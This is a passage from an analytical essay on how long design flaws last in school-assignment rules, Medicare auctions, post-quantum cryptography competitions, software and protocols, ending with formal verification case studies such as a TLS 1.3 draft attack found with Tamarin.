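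The same thing happens whenever walk-zone children would win at least half the seats without a reserve, because a reserve that a school fills first only guarantees a minimum. Such a reserve can be sensible, and it still helps walk-zone children at schools where outsiders would otherwise take most of the seats. But the school committee had presented its plan as a compromise between two factions, and in practice one of them got almost everything it wanted.

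### Measuring the effect in Boston

From 2005, Boston assigned children to schools with an algorithm called deferred acceptance. Each child applies to their favorite school, which provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected children apply to their next choice, and this continues until no one is rejected. Families can't gain by misstating their preferences, so Dur and colleagues could rerun the algorithm on the real lists from 2009 to 2012 under different rules. The table gives their results for K1, the kindergarten grade that children enter at age four.

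| Rule | Applicants assigned to a school in their walk zone |
|---|---|
| No reserve | 46.2% |
| Half reserved, reserved seats filled first | 46.6% |
| Boston's actual rule | 47.2% |
| Half reserved, filled partly before and partly after the open seats | 50.7% |
| Half reserved, reserved seats filled last | 54.8% |
| All seats reserved | 57.4% |

Boston's actual rule filled reserved seats first, with a slight exception for children who had siblings at a school outside their walk zone. Abolishing the reserve would have changed the assignment of only 3% of K1 applicants, while reserving every seat would have changed 19%. Boston could have produced about the same result as its actual rule by reserving 5% to 10% of seats and filling them last. The order in which seats were filled made almost no difference to how many children got their first choice.

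The algorithm had to be rerun because theory alone does not determine the citywide effect. Dur and colleagues prove that filling a school's reserved seats later never reduces the number of walk-zone children at that school, if nothing else changes. But a child who loses a seat there applies elsewhere and may displace someone else. In one of their examples, with eight children and four schools, making this change at one school reduces the total number of children assigned to schools in their walk zones from six to five.

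### How disclosure ended the reserve

In 2012 Boston's mayor, Thomas Menino, called for a system that put more children in schools near home. Some supporters of neighborhood schools already suspected that too few children were getting into them, but couldn't explain why. The economists Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez shared early results with school officials, and their team's findings were presented to the mayor's advisory committee. According to the minutes, one member said the results matched what parents had been reporting.

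School officials first recommended filling some reserved seats before the open ones and some after. Supporters of school choice fought to keep the existing order. One group warned that giving walk-zone children more of an advantage would harm Black and Hispanic students, who relied more on schools outside their areas. Others argued that if the reserve did so little, the city might as well abolish it. The mayor's committee wanted to keep the existing order and revisit the issue in two years, but the superintendent, Carol Johnson, overruled the committee. She argued that the priority did not really help children attend schools closer to home, although people may have believed it did.

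In March 2013 Boston voted to abolish walk-zone priority for elementary and middle schools and to adopt a new system that based each family's choice of schools on its address. The flaw had lasted about 13 years, although the measurements cover only the last four. Boston used a different algorithm before 2005, so the effect may have differed then.

### Medicare's median price

Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, pays for equipment such as wheelchairs, hospital beds and oxygen tanks. A 1997 law called for auctions to reduce costs. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, began trials in 1999 with prices based on an average of the winning bids. It switched to the median in 2007 and held auctions using the median in nine metropolitan areas in November 2009.

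Cramton, Ellermeyer and Katzman write in *Designed to Fail* that CMS accepted the lowest bids until the winners had enough capacity to meet estimated demand. It then offered every winner a price equal to the median winning bid, and any winner could, at no cost, refuse to sign a contract.

Suppose Medicare needs five beds, and six suppliers can each provide one, at costs of $100, $200 and so on up to $600. Suppliers accept any price that covers their costs.

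| Price rule | Bids | Price | Beds supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest losing bid | Everyone bids their cost | $600 | 5 |
| Median winning bid | Everyone bids their cost | $300 | 3 |
| Median winning bid | The $500 supplier bids $0, others bid their cost | $200 | 2 |
| Median winning bid | Everyone bids $0 | $0 | 0 |

With honest bids, the median price is too low for the two most expensive winners, so they refuse to sign. The supplier with costs of $500 can also bid $0 without risk, because it can refuse to sign if the price is below $500. The low bid makes it more likely to win. Cramton and colleagues show that such bids are rational if winners can refuse without penalty, but CMS described them as "irrational, infeasible" and introduced minimum bids to prevent them. In a standard auction with binding bids and a price equal to the lowest losing bid, every supplier's best strategy is to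 bid its true cost.

### The experts' letters

In September 2010 a group of economists and other auction specialists wrote to Pete Stark, who chaired the health subcommittee of the House Ways and Means Committee. The title of Cramton's *Letter from 167 Concerned Auction Experts on Medicare Competitive Bidding Program* gives the number who signed. Athey, Ausubel and colleagues (2010), in *Comments of Concerned Auction Experts on the Medicare Competitive Bidding Program*, set out four problems:

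- Winners could withdraw their bids.
- The median price was below what half the winners had bid.
- CMS chose winners by a weighted average of their bids on many products, which gave suppliers a reason to bid low on products with too much weight and high on those with too little.
- CMS did not explain how it decided each supplier's capacity, and ten months after the bidding it had still not named the winners.

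The Gray Sheet's *Economists find flaws in DME competitive bidding* reported that Stark forwarded the experts' criticisms to the head of CMS. On 17 June 2011, 244 experts wrote to President Obama. The trade publication HomeCare (2011) reported that they asked the executive branch to intervene because CMS had disregarded their advice. *Letter from 244 Concerned Auction Experts on the Medicare Competitive* (Cramton, 2012) includes their complaint that CMS had taken no serious steps to fix "the obvious flaws". They predicted "complete market failure in theory" and cited laboratory evidence of partial failure.

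The flaw in the median price stayed hidden for at most about three and a half years, counting from the rule's publication in April 2007 to the first letter, or less than a year counting from the auctions in November 2009. The weighted averages dated from the 1999 trials, and Brett Katzman and Kerry Anne McGeary published a criticism of them nine years later, in 2008.

### The Caltech experiments

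Two Caltech undergraduates, Brian Merlob and Yuanjun Zhang, and their economics professor, Charles Plott, published the laboratory evidence in 2012. *Medicare auction will face severe difficulties, research shows* (Woo, 2012) describes the design. Students at Caltech and the University of Maryland had to pass a quiz on the rules before taking part in computerized auctions with 12 or 16 bidders. Each bidder had one generic item to sell, and its cost varied from bidder to bidder.

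The researchers varied the price rule and whether winners had to honor their bids. Woo and Cramton and colleagues report the following results:

| | Winners must honor their bids | Winners can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Price is the lowest losing bid | The buyer got everything it needed from the cheapest sellers | Low-ball bids and shortages |
| Price is the median winning bid | Large inefficiencies in who won and how much they supplied | Low-ball bids, some of $0, and shortages |

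The experiment showed that fixing either rule alone would not be enough. When bidders knew each other's costs, the median-price auction performed worst of all the formats tested, even though an efficient outcome was possible in theory.

The student auctions left out much of the real market, where suppliers bid on many products and have reputations to protect. Plott thought the theory was a clear warning but acknowledged that only data could show how the auction would perform in such a complex setting.

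### Whether the auction failed in practice

In April 2012 the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, reported that the auctions had saved taxpayers $202.1 million in 2011 without harming anyone's health. It predicted savings of $42.8 billion over ten years for taxpayers and patients. But Woo reports that Peter Cramton, a leading critic, found in a preliminary analysis that suppliers had dropped out, claims for equipment had fallen, and patients had gone to emergency rooms and hospitals more often as a result.

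The savings do not settle the dispute, because Medicare would also spend less if prices were too low and patients went without equipment. Health outcomes are better evidence, and CMS still maintains its monitoring has found no harm compared with areas without auctions. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since CMS was defending its program and Cramton had proposed an alternative.

The program did not collapse as the critics' theory suggested it might. Cramton and Katzman (2011) argued that CMS was delaying disaster by "playing the quantity game". The 2011 letter explains that CMS decided how much each supplier could provide, which affected how many bids it accepted and therefore the median price. If Cramton and Katzman were right, officials' discretion was hiding the flaw in the formal rule. That explanation makes the critics' prediction harder to test.

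Athey and colleagues had warned that using weighted averages would produce prices unrelated to costs, and evidence from CMS later supported this criticism. CMS (2018) reported that in every round since 2011, some complicated products had ended up cheaper than simpler versions. For example, a walker with wheels could cost less than one without.

### Rules adopted since

CMS changed both rules that Merlob, Plott and Zhang had tested. Its *Supporting Statement Part A* traces a new requirement that bidders post a bond to a law Congress passed in 2015. Suppliers lose the bond if they bid at or below the median winning bid and then refuse a contract, so the penalty targets low-ball bidders.

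In 2018 CMS replaced the median with the highest winning bid, so no winner would receive less than it had asked for. The experts' 2010 letter had described this price as standard. CMS also replaced the weighted averages with a single bid on the main product in each category. According to CMS's *Lead Item Pricing Fact Sheet*, the new method began with the 2021 round. However, CMS removed every category from that round except back and knee braces and offered contracts only for those, so the new price rule had little real-world testing.

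The price rule has since changed again. Under CMS's *Durable Medical Equipment, Prosthetics, Orthotics, and Supplies Competitive Bidding Program* (2025), the price is the 75th percentile of the winning bids, so some winners may again receive less than they bid. CMS also screens for low-ball bids. CMS's *FY 2027 Inpatient Rehabilitation Facilities (IRF) Prospective Payment System (PPS) Final Rule* (2026) raised the bond from $50,000 to $100,000 for products that suppliers can deliver nationwide, to deter "disingenuous bids".

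The next contracts are due to start by January 2028. *CMS Posts Competitive Bidding Registration Tools* (Wolfson, 2026) reported in November that registration materials were available. CMS's *Determining the Number of Contract Awards and Calculating a Single Payment Amount* lists 3 to 10 planned contracts per category. With so few suppliers, even one refusal could matter, although CMS can award extra contracts if needed to meet demand.

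### Who could see the failures and who had a reason to report them

| Rule | Who could see the failure | Who had a reason to report it | Who had a reason not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG auction | Anyone who worked through a suitable example | Economists looking for new results | Bidders who could profit from false names |
| Boston's reserve | Officials with the complete records and lottery numbers | Supporters of neighborhood schools | Supporters of school choice who understood the rule |
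| Medicare's auction | Suppliers and auction experts | Suppliers who were losing money | Officials responsible for the program |

In Boston, families with a reason to complain lacked the evidence because each saw only its own child's assignment, which looked much the same whether the reserve worked or not. The order of filling seats seemed a minor technical detail, so even people who knew about it had little reason to examine it. The economists needed the city's permission to use its records.

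A bidder who loses a VCG auction to someone using false names can't tell that two of the winners are the same person. Few sellers used the auction, so there were also few cases to investigate. Ausubel and Milgrom think the risk of low revenue is reason enough not to use it for most practical purposes.

Medicare's suppliers could compare the price with their own costs as soon as CMS announced it, but officials could easily dismiss their complaints because suppliers would object to almost any price cut. The auction experts were harder to dismiss on those grounds, and they could identify the problem from the published rules. Still, CMS took eight years after the experts' first letter to abandon the median price, whereas Boston abolished its reserve within months of the economists' presentation.

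## How long flaws last and what predicts it

The flaws described so far lasted from a few weeks to 65 years before anyone reported them publicly.

| Flaw | Clock starts at | First public report | Latency in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative vote weight in Germany's revised law | Adoption, 2011 | 2011 | Under 1 |
| Replay in the Needham–Schroeder symmetric protocol | Publication, 1978 | 1981 | 3 |
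| Medicare's median price | Publication, 2007 | 2010 | 3.5 |
| Boston's walk-zone reserve | Adoption, 1999 | 2012 | 13 |
| Key reinstallation in WPA2 | Adoption, 2004 | 2017 | 13 |
| OCB3 with short nonces | Publication, 2011 | 2024 | 13 |
| Forgery in OCB2 | Publication, 2004 | 2018 | 14 |
| Impersonation in the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol | Publication, 1978 | 1995 | 17 |
| False names in the VCG auction | Publication, 1973 | 1999 | 26 |
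| Alabama paradox | Adoption, 1850 | 1881 | 31 |
| Negative vote weight in Germany's earlier law | Adoption, 1957 | 1994 | 37 |
| No-show paradox in instant-runoff voting | Adoption, 1918 | 1983 | 65 |

Half of these flaws lasted 14 years or more, but that figure is a poor guide to how long a typical flaw lasts. Flaws that took a long time to find are more likely to become famous, and flaws that are still hidden can't appear in the list. The start dates also aren't comparable, because some are publication dates and others are adoption dates.

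A better estimate requires a complete list of similar mechanisms made public at the same time and a record of which ones people later broke, both of which cryptography has.

### The fate of 69 cryptographic designs

In 2017 the US standards agency NIST published 69 complete submissions to a competition for post-quantum cryptography, encryption and signature schemes intended to resist quantum computers. Bernstein checked what had happened to all of them by 1 November 2023. He chose this group because it was large and well known, and because NIST had fixed its membership, which left him little room to pick cases that would give an interesting result.

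His threshold for a break, as noted earlier, was the cost of breaking the cipher AES-128, which NIST put at about 2^143 basic operations. Several rules kept the count low:

- An attack had to defeat a property that the designers had claimed. Researchers found a fast attack on LEDAkem in the first round, but it did not count because LEDAkem's designers had never claimed to resist attacks of that type.
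- The attack had to work on the 2017 version. Attacks on later revisions of two designs, qTESLA and MQDSS, did not count.
- Bugs in the accompanying software did not count.
- Doubtful cases counted as unbroken. The documentation for a later version of Kyber, an encryption scheme, put the cost of attacking its smallest version between 2^135 and 2^165 operations, which could be above or below the threshold.

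Researchers broke 21 designs in the first round, which ended in January 2019, and another 12 by November 2023.

| Group | Designs | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Survived the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Survived, and NIST selected them for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Survived, but NIST dropped them | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Most of the failures were severe. Bernstein lists demonstrated attacks on 20 of the 33 designs. For one of these, WalnutDSA, an attacker could forge a signature in under a second. He estimates the computation needed to attack the other 13, and only one of them, EMBLEM, was close to the threshold. A somewhat stricter or looser threshold would therefore have changed the total very little, unless it was loose enough to include the doubtful lattice schemes.

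News from 2026 does not clearly add to the 33. NIST based its standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA on Kyber and Dilithium, two of the unbroken designs. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography on 30 November, the anoni.net community reported in *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026). An internal Claude model found the results, which describe a new way for a quantum computer to attack such schemes, according to News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). But even 2^1000 operations would not break the smallest keys, Antipov (2026) reported in *Claude нашёл квантовый алгоритм против задач*. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) also described the standards as secure against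 the attack, and under Bernstein's rules the attack breaks neither design.

Encryption Consulting (2026) reported that the designers of another scheme, HAWK, withdrew it in July after an attack reduced its security margin. HAWK was in a later NIST competition and is not one of the 69. A full recount could still find more breaks, since researchers improved general attacks on lattices every year from 2018 to 2023.

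### How discovery slowed after the first round

The first round lasted about 13 months, and 48 of the 69 designs (69.6%) survived it. If the hazard rate had stayed constant, the share surviving all 70 months to November 2023 would have been

0.696^(70/13) ≈ 0.14.

Researchers would then have broken 86% of the designs, or about 59, but they had broken only 48%. The annual hazard was about 33% during the first round and 6% afterwards.

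These hazards are for all designs, including any that have no flaw, so the slowdown has at least two explanations. Suppose that 48% of the designs had a flaw and that each flaw had a constant hazard of 93% a year. We would then expect 21 breaks in the first round and 33 by November 2023, as observed, and almost none of the survivors would have a flaw. Alternatively, suppose that all 36 survivors have flaws, each with a hazard of only 2% a year. We would then expect only three or four breaks from this group in the 57 months after the first round, and those could easily be among the 12 that occurred. We can't tell from the counts which assumption is closer to the truth.

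The breaks also came in clusters. Going by the papers Bernstein cites, researchers reported ten of the 12 later breaks in 2020 and the other two in 2022. One paper broke four related designs, and two others broke two each. A single new idea can expose several flaws, so a year without new breaks is weak evidence that few flaws are left.

The first-round result may be typical of competitions. Bernstein mentions an estimate from the earlier contest that produced AES, in which researchers broke about a third of the 15 submissions within 12 months.

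### SIKE, a late break

SIKE was one of the two designs broken in 2022. It used isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. Each of two parties chose a secret isogeny and published the curve it led to. They also published where their isogenies sent certain agreed points, because each needed the other's points to compute the shared key.

SIKE was built on SIDH, a key exchange that cryptographers had published in 2011. Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE in a large experiment, and supporters advertised that it had gone a decade without a successful attack. In July 2022 NIST kept it for the competition's fourth round, noting its small keys. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke a version at the lowest security level in about ten minutes on one processor core. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently found a fast attack. Later work reduced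 the time to 11 seconds, even for the largest version.

The attacks exploit the extra points that each party published, and an older isogeny scheme that doesn't publish them appears unaffected. The attack by Castryck and Decru relies on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, so the main tool was available from the start. The flaw lasted 11 years from SIDH's publication, or less than five from SIKE's entry into the competition. Years of public study therefore don't prove that a design is safe, though we can't tell from one case how often designs that survive this long later fail. Bernstein also cautions against judging NIST's process by this one choice, because the fourth round included very few designs.

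### Lifetimes of software flaws

Software provides much larger samples. When developers fix a security flaw, their version-control system records which lines they changed and when someone had last edited those lines. Researchers use these records to estimate when the flaw began.

Alexopoulos and colleagues collected 5,914 flaws in 11 open-source projects. They estimated when each flaw was introduced by averaging the dates of earlier edits to the code its fix changed, giving more weight to edits that accounted for more of that code. They tested the method on 1,171 flaws whose origins people had already traced. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, but the errors mostly canceled out, and the average estimated lifetime was 117 days too long. An earlier method, which used only the most recent edit, gave an average 347 days too short.

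*The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* (Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues) traced 3,663 flaws in 1,096 projects. It checked a sample of 376 links between a flaw and an earlier edit and found that 68% were correct. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) studied 22 years of flaws in the operating system OpenBSD and nine years in the web browser Firefox.

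| Study | Software | Flaws | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 11 projects | 5,914 | 1,078 days |
| Iannone and colleagues | 1,096 projects | 3,663 | At least 511 days |
| Shi and colleagues | OpenBSD | 263 | 477 days |
| Shi and colleagues | Firefox | 1,630 | 308 days |

The method has a large effect on the measured lifetime. Alexopoulos and colleagues also studied Firefox and found a median of 1,082 days, more than three times the figure in the last row. Shi and colleagues measured each flaw's lifetime from the first public release after the most recent relevant edit. They also treated any flaw older than the 2011 release of Firefox 4.0 as dating from that release. Both choices shorten the measured lifetimes.

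Most software flaws in these studies lasted a few years at most, but in OpenBSD, 10% lasted more than 7.3 years. Flaws in Alexopoulos and colleagues' sample lasted an average of 1,501 days, or about four years, which corresponds to a constant hazard of 24% a year. Project averages ranged from about two years for the browser Chromium to almost nine for Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. All these studies count only flaws that someone eventually fixed, so the true averages could be longer.

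These figures may already be out of date, because the data in all three studies end around 2020. If AI tools now find old flaws faster, a flaw of any age is more likely to be found in a given year, and the measured lifetimes overstate how long today's flaws will last.

### Why software bugs are an imperfect comparison

A code bug is a mistake in one program, and its maintainers can fix it without changing the rules the program implements. A design flaw is in the rules themselves, so every program that follows them correctly has it, and fixing it may require a new standard or a new law. WPA2's flaw was in the design, although some versions of Linux and Android added a coding mistake that made it worse.

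Software bugs are often easier to notice than flaws in formal mechanisms. A program may crash or return an answer that is plainly wrong, and testers can try millions of inputs automatically. When a voting rule harms the voters who follow it, the count still produces a winner and looks normal. Software also changes constantly, so developers keep adding new flaws while they remove old ones, whereas Hamilton's method had the same flaw in 1881 as in 1850.

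Some failures don't fit either category. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) gives the example of KyberSlash, an attack that recovers secrets from how long Kyber software takes to run. Most Kyber libraries have issued patches for it. The Kyber specification doesn't cover running time, so a program could follow it exactly and still be insecure. Cryptographers would not usually call this an attack on Kyber itself, but it still exposes users.

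Data on how long software flaws last are therefore most useful for showing how much those lifetimes vary and how measurement affects the result. They cannot replace data on protocols or voting rules.

### Possible predictors of a long delay

The cases and studies suggest seven possible predictors. Researchers have comparative data on expert attention, rewards for finders and a preference for speed, although other differences could explain the results. The evidence for unstated assumptions, complexity, rare failing inputs and the presence of a proof comes mainly from individual cases.

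### Expert attention

In the first nine years of each project, the average flaw lasted 549 days in Firefox and 1,227 days in OpenBSD before developers fixed it. Shi and colleagues suggest that Firefox's larger community of developers and its test releases helped get flaws fixed sooner. But the nine years began in 1998 for OpenBSD and in 2011 for Firefox, and tools for finding flaws were better by 2011. Firefox also had almost ten times as many known flaws per line of code, so the shorter average lifetime of its flaws did not make it the safer program.

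Expert attention seems to help most when experts already suspect a particular kind of failure. Experts studied both SIKE and OCB2 for more than a decade before anyone broke them, but after the first report on OCB2, researchers found much stronger attacks in less than three weeks. Critics of Germany's revised electoral law were similarly fast because they knew what to look for.

Nobody has tested this properly, because nobody records how many hours experts spend on each mechanism or which questions they ask. Bernstein proposes measuring how cryptanalysts divide their time and comparing that with the attacks they miss.

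### Rewards for finders

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, pays people who report security flaws. This may be another reason Firefox's flaws didn't last as long, but the data can't separate the effect of payments from the effects of test releases or the larger community.

The post-quantum competition shows more clearly how incentives affect where researchers look for flaws. None of the 33 breaks used a quantum attack, even though the competition sought designs that resist quantum computers. Searching every AES-128 key takes about 2^128 ordinary operations or 2^64 quantum operations, and an attack could break a design by beating either number. For almost every submission, the best known attacks were closer to beating the 2^128 figure for ordinary operations. A researcher who wanted to announce a break therefore had good reason to work on ordinary attacks.

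Bernstein points to a paper in which Albrecht and colleagues estimated that quantum versions of faster lattice algorithms would beat earlier quantum attacks at sizes relevant to real cryptography. They stressed, however, that this did not invalidate the submissions' claimed security levels. A detailed study of the resources these quantum attacks would need took several more years to appear. Bernstein acknowledges other possible explanations for the lack of quantum breaks. Quantum attacks may matter only for a few kinds of cryptography, or they may be too hard to find.

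People who find flaws can also have reasons to keep quiet. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes weaknesses that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic found while testing unreleased AI models. The companies confirmed the weaknesses on 5 December 2026 and said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected, but withheld their methods and the exact discovery dates. A future study that dates the discovery from a full public report will overstate how long nobody knew about these weaknesses.

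### A preference for speed

Researchers later broke 10 of the 28 designs that NIST selected after the first round, but only 2 of the 20 still-unbroken designs that it dropped. Bernstein calculated a chance below 1% that random selection would do this badly, which he defined as at least ten failures among the selected designs and no more than 12 among all 48. If we take the 12 failures as given, a random choice of 28 designs would include at least ten of them about 4% of the time.

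One of Bernstein's explanations is that NIST gave more weight to speed than to security, and that faster designs tend to be less secure. The second claim is plausible because shorter keys and fewer steps make a scheme faster but often easier to attack. However, he did not compare the speeds of the broken and unbroken designs, and NIST did not publish the weight it gave to each criterion. SIKE fits this explanation poorly, because its main attraction was small keys rather than fast computation.

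Another explanation is that researchers may have examined the designs NIST selected more closely, leaving flaws in the dropped designs undiscovered. In that case, NIST may even have chosen well. In Bernstein's hypothetical example, later attacks break six more of the dropped designs and none of the selected ones. The failure rate would then be 37.5% for all 48 survivors, slightly above the 35.7% for those NIST selected.

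There is some evidence against this explanation. NIST dropped several designs that closely resembled ones it kept, and many attacks apply equally to both. For example, one attack on a family of signature schemes affected GeMSS, which NIST had selected, and also DualModeMS and Gui, which it had dropped. However, the paper that published the attack gives detailed figures only for GeMSS, as we would expect if selection attracts attention.

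Bernstein also warns that the failures were not independent. A single paper broke four selected designs that used the same kind of error-correcting code, and another broke the closely related LEDAkem and LEDApkc. If each of these groups counts as one design, researchers broke 6 of 24 selected designs and 2 of 20 dropped ones. Choosing designs at random would then give a result at least this bad about 19% of the time. One paper also broke the two dropped designs that failed, BIG QUAKE and Round2, and counting them as one lowers the figure to 9%. With so few independent failures, NIST's poor record could be bad luck and is weak evidence that a preference for speed causes flaws.

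### Unstated assumptions

In several of the longest-lasting cases, the attack was simple once someone questioned an assumption. Lowe considered a dishonest user, and critics of the VCG auction considered a bidder who used two names. The OCB2 proof assumed that the scheme always obeyed a certain restriction, but an attacker could make the scheme violate it.

Two more examples from the competition are BIG QUAKE and Round2, which Mihir Bellare, Hannah Davis and Felix Günther broke in a paper on security proofs that assume several independent random functions. Real schemes often build all of these functions from a single hash function, and doing so carelessly can let an attacker recover the key. Researchers reported these flaws a little over two years after NIST published the designs, so a flaw of this kind does not always last for decades.

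This pattern is hard to turn into a prediction because every mechanism has unstated assumptions, most of them harmless, and people usually identify the important one only after the flaw is public. A fair test would be to have experts list each design's unstated assumptions in advance, then check whether flaws lasted longer in designs with longer lists.

### Complexity and combined parts

The flaws in WPA2 and OCB2 arose from the way sound components interacted. Germany's negative vote weight came from combining national party totals, state lists and constituency seats. An expert can examine each part of such a mechanism and still miss the flaw.

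Software studies offer limited support. Iannone and colleagues found that a typical flaw resulted from at least four separate changes to the code, often made during routine maintenance. This suggests that flaws can build up through changes that each seem harmless, but it does not show that such flaws last longer. Shi and colleagues found that the modules with the most flaws did not always have the most flaws per line, and that some small modules had very high rates.

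Flaws can also stay hidden for a long time in simple mechanisms. The core of the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol has three messages, and Hamilton's method can be explained in two sentences. Complexity may make flaws more common without being necessary for them to stay hidden for long.

### Rarity of failing inputs

If testers try inputs at random, rare failures should take longer to find. Suppose one input in a million causes a failure and testers try 10,000 new inputs a year. They would have about a 1% chance of finding the flaw each year, and the average wait would be about 100 years.

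The historical cases do not follow this pattern. The Alabama paradox and Germany's negative vote weight occurred often, and the forgery against OCB2 always works, but ordinary use did not reveal these flaws. Someone had to compare seat allocations for two house sizes, recalculate an election result with different votes, or forge a message.

Researchers found a much rarer failure sooner. LEDAcrypt, which combined LEDAkem and LEDApkc, had a class of weak keys. In a version meant to be very secure, an attacker could recover about one key in 230 trillion with a manageable amount of work. The researchers reported this in 2020, less than three years after NIST published the original submissions. They found the weak keys by analyzing the scheme's structure, so the keys' rarity mattered little.

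Rarity is probably a better predictor for software, where automated tools try huge numbers of inputs, but even there the evidence is limited. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference between the lifetimes of different types of flaw within Linux, Chromium or Firefox, although a flaw's type is only a rough guide to how often it causes a failure.

### The presence of a proof

WPA2 and OCB2 both had published security proofs, but nobody has compared them with similar designs that had none, so these two cases can't show whether a proof keeps flaws hidden longer.

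Bernstein finds that neither side of the debate over security proofs has compared how often schemes fail with and without them. The cryptographer Ivan Damgård argued that designers should insist on proofs because most design errors allow attacks that a proof would have ruled out, but he supported this with individual examples. Critics have collected many failures of schemes with proofs, but they haven't counted how many schemes had proofs or how often the others failed. If most published schemes have proofs, most failures will involve schemes with proofs, whether or not proofs help.

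The 69 submissions could provide a better test, since researchers already know which ones failed and roughly when. Someone would first have to decide what counts as a proof, because many submissions came with formal arguments that differed in what they assumed and how much of the design they covered. Reviewers would also have to judge the proofs without knowing which designs later failed, or they would be tempted to call a proof inadequate because the design had broken.

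## What formal verification finds early and what it misses

Formal verification has caught flaws in some important designs before release. It has also missed attacks, usually because the verified model differed from the real mechanism.

### What people supply and what the tools return

| Tool | What a person supplies | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| Tamarin, ProVerif | Rules for each participant, equations for the encryption, the properties to check, and sometimes hints | A proof for the model, an attack, or no answer |
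| SAT solver | Conditions on a list of true-or-false variables | Values that meet every condition, or the answer that none exist |
| Isabelle, EasyCrypt, Lean | Definitions, a theorem and a step-by-step proof | Acceptance, or the step that fails |

Tamarin and ProVerif analyze protocols automatically. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, distinguishes tools that search a limited number of sessions from those that cover an unlimited number. Lowe's model in FDR had a fixed number of sessions, but Tamarin and ProVerif allow any number.

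A Tamarin user writes rules such as "a device that is ready may encrypt its name and send it" and properties such as "the attacker never learns an installed key". The built-in attacker controls the whole network. Tamarin then starts from a hypothetical violation of the property and searches for a run that could produce it.

The Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol is an example. Suppose Bob finishes a session with Alice, but Alice never started one with him. Bob encrypted his nonce so that only Alice could read it, and he got it back, so Alice must have returned it in one of her own sessions. That session can't have been with Bob, by assumption, but it could have been with Charlie, and in that case the steps form Lowe's attack. After Lowe's repair, Alice would see Bob's name and refuse to answer Charlie, so neither case is possible and the property holds.

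For large protocols, Tamarin may never finish. The user then studies the partial proof and suggests intermediate statements, which Tamarin must also prove. ProVerif usually needs less help but can describe fewer protocols.

With a proof assistant such as Isabelle, EasyCrypt or Lean, a person writes the proof as a series of commands. The proof assistant applies each command and shows what remains to be proved. Users still have to trust the proof assistant. Barthe notes that EasyCrypt has no formal account of what its programs mean, so nobody can use EasyCrypt to justify its own rules for reasoning about programs.

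### An authentication flaw in the TLS 1.3 drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) mostly repaired older versions of TLS after attacks appeared. It began drafting TLS 1.3 in spring 2014 and invited researchers to analyze the drafts before release, according to *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3* (Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, 2017).

Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, modeled draft 10 in Tamarin and proved that it met its main goals. They then added a proposed feature that let a server ask a client to identify itself after the connection was open. The extended model revealed an attack:

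1. Alice connects to Charlie, who is dishonest, and Charlie connects to Bob. Each pair creates a key for resuming its connection later.
2. Alice resumes her connection with Charlie. He copies her nonce into a new handshake with Bob, and copies Bob's nonce back to her. The two handshakes now match except for their "Finished" messages, which depend on the resumption keys. Charlie knows both keys, so he can compute these messages himself.
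3. Charlie asks Bob for something that requires a client's signature. Bob requests the signature, and Charlie passes the request to Alice.
4. Alice signs a hash, or short digest, of the handshake messages, which leaves out the Finished messages. Her signature therefore fits Charlie's handshake with Bob too. Charlie forwards it, and Bob accepts him as Alice.

The attack uses the same trick as Lowe's, but this time the analysts included dishonest users in their model from the start. Draft 11 made the signature cover the Finished message. Someone had already suggested this change, but the IETF working group had not realized that security depended on it.

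The flaw was less than two years old, counting from the start of drafting. Cremers and colleagues had told the working group about it by 21 February 2016, when they presented their results at a workshop. The IETF did not publish the standard until August 2018, so the flaw never reached it.

This early warning took considerable work because the researchers had to guide Tamarin by hand, and the drafts changed so quickly that an analysis could be out of date within months. For draft 21, the team built a substantially different model that covered six of the eight properties the specification promised. It did not check whether participants could be forced onto weaker encryption or whether their identities stayed hidden. A separate ProVerif analysis of draft 18 had covered forced use of weaker encryption but not the delayed request for a client's signature.

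The draft 21 model also showed that a server could reject a client's certificate without notifying the client, so the client could not determine whether the server was treating it as authenticated. Cremers and colleagues warned that this could cause security problems in applications that assumed stronger guarantees.

### Two flaws in a log-replication protocol

A proof assistant can expose a flaw by rejecting a step that its user thought was valid. *A Formally Verified Protocol for Log Replication with Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Wanner, Chuat and Perrig, 2020) presents Logres, a protocol that keeps identical copies of a log on several servers even if a minority of them are malicious. Each server proposes entries, and the servers simultaneously run a separate agreement procedure for each proposer.

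The researchers had already worked out a proof on paper. When they entered it into Isabelle, the program rejected some of the steps, which led them to two flaws:

- Signatures did not specify which agreement procedure they belonged to. An attacker could reuse a signature from one procedure in another and stop the servers from producing a valid log.
- An attacker could make some servers leave the agreement phase too early, which also blocked the log.

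The fix for the first flaw was to tie each signature to the proposer, much as Lowe had added Bob's name. The paper that introduced Logres gives no dates for the earlier versions, but it reported both flaws, so their latency from publication was zero.

The model took about 300 lines and the proofs about 1,000. They assume that attackers cannot forge signatures and that messages between honest servers always arrive unchanged. Wanner and colleagues left it to the protocol's users to prevent attackers from flooding a server with requests.

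### Repaired proofs for Dilithium and SPHINCS+

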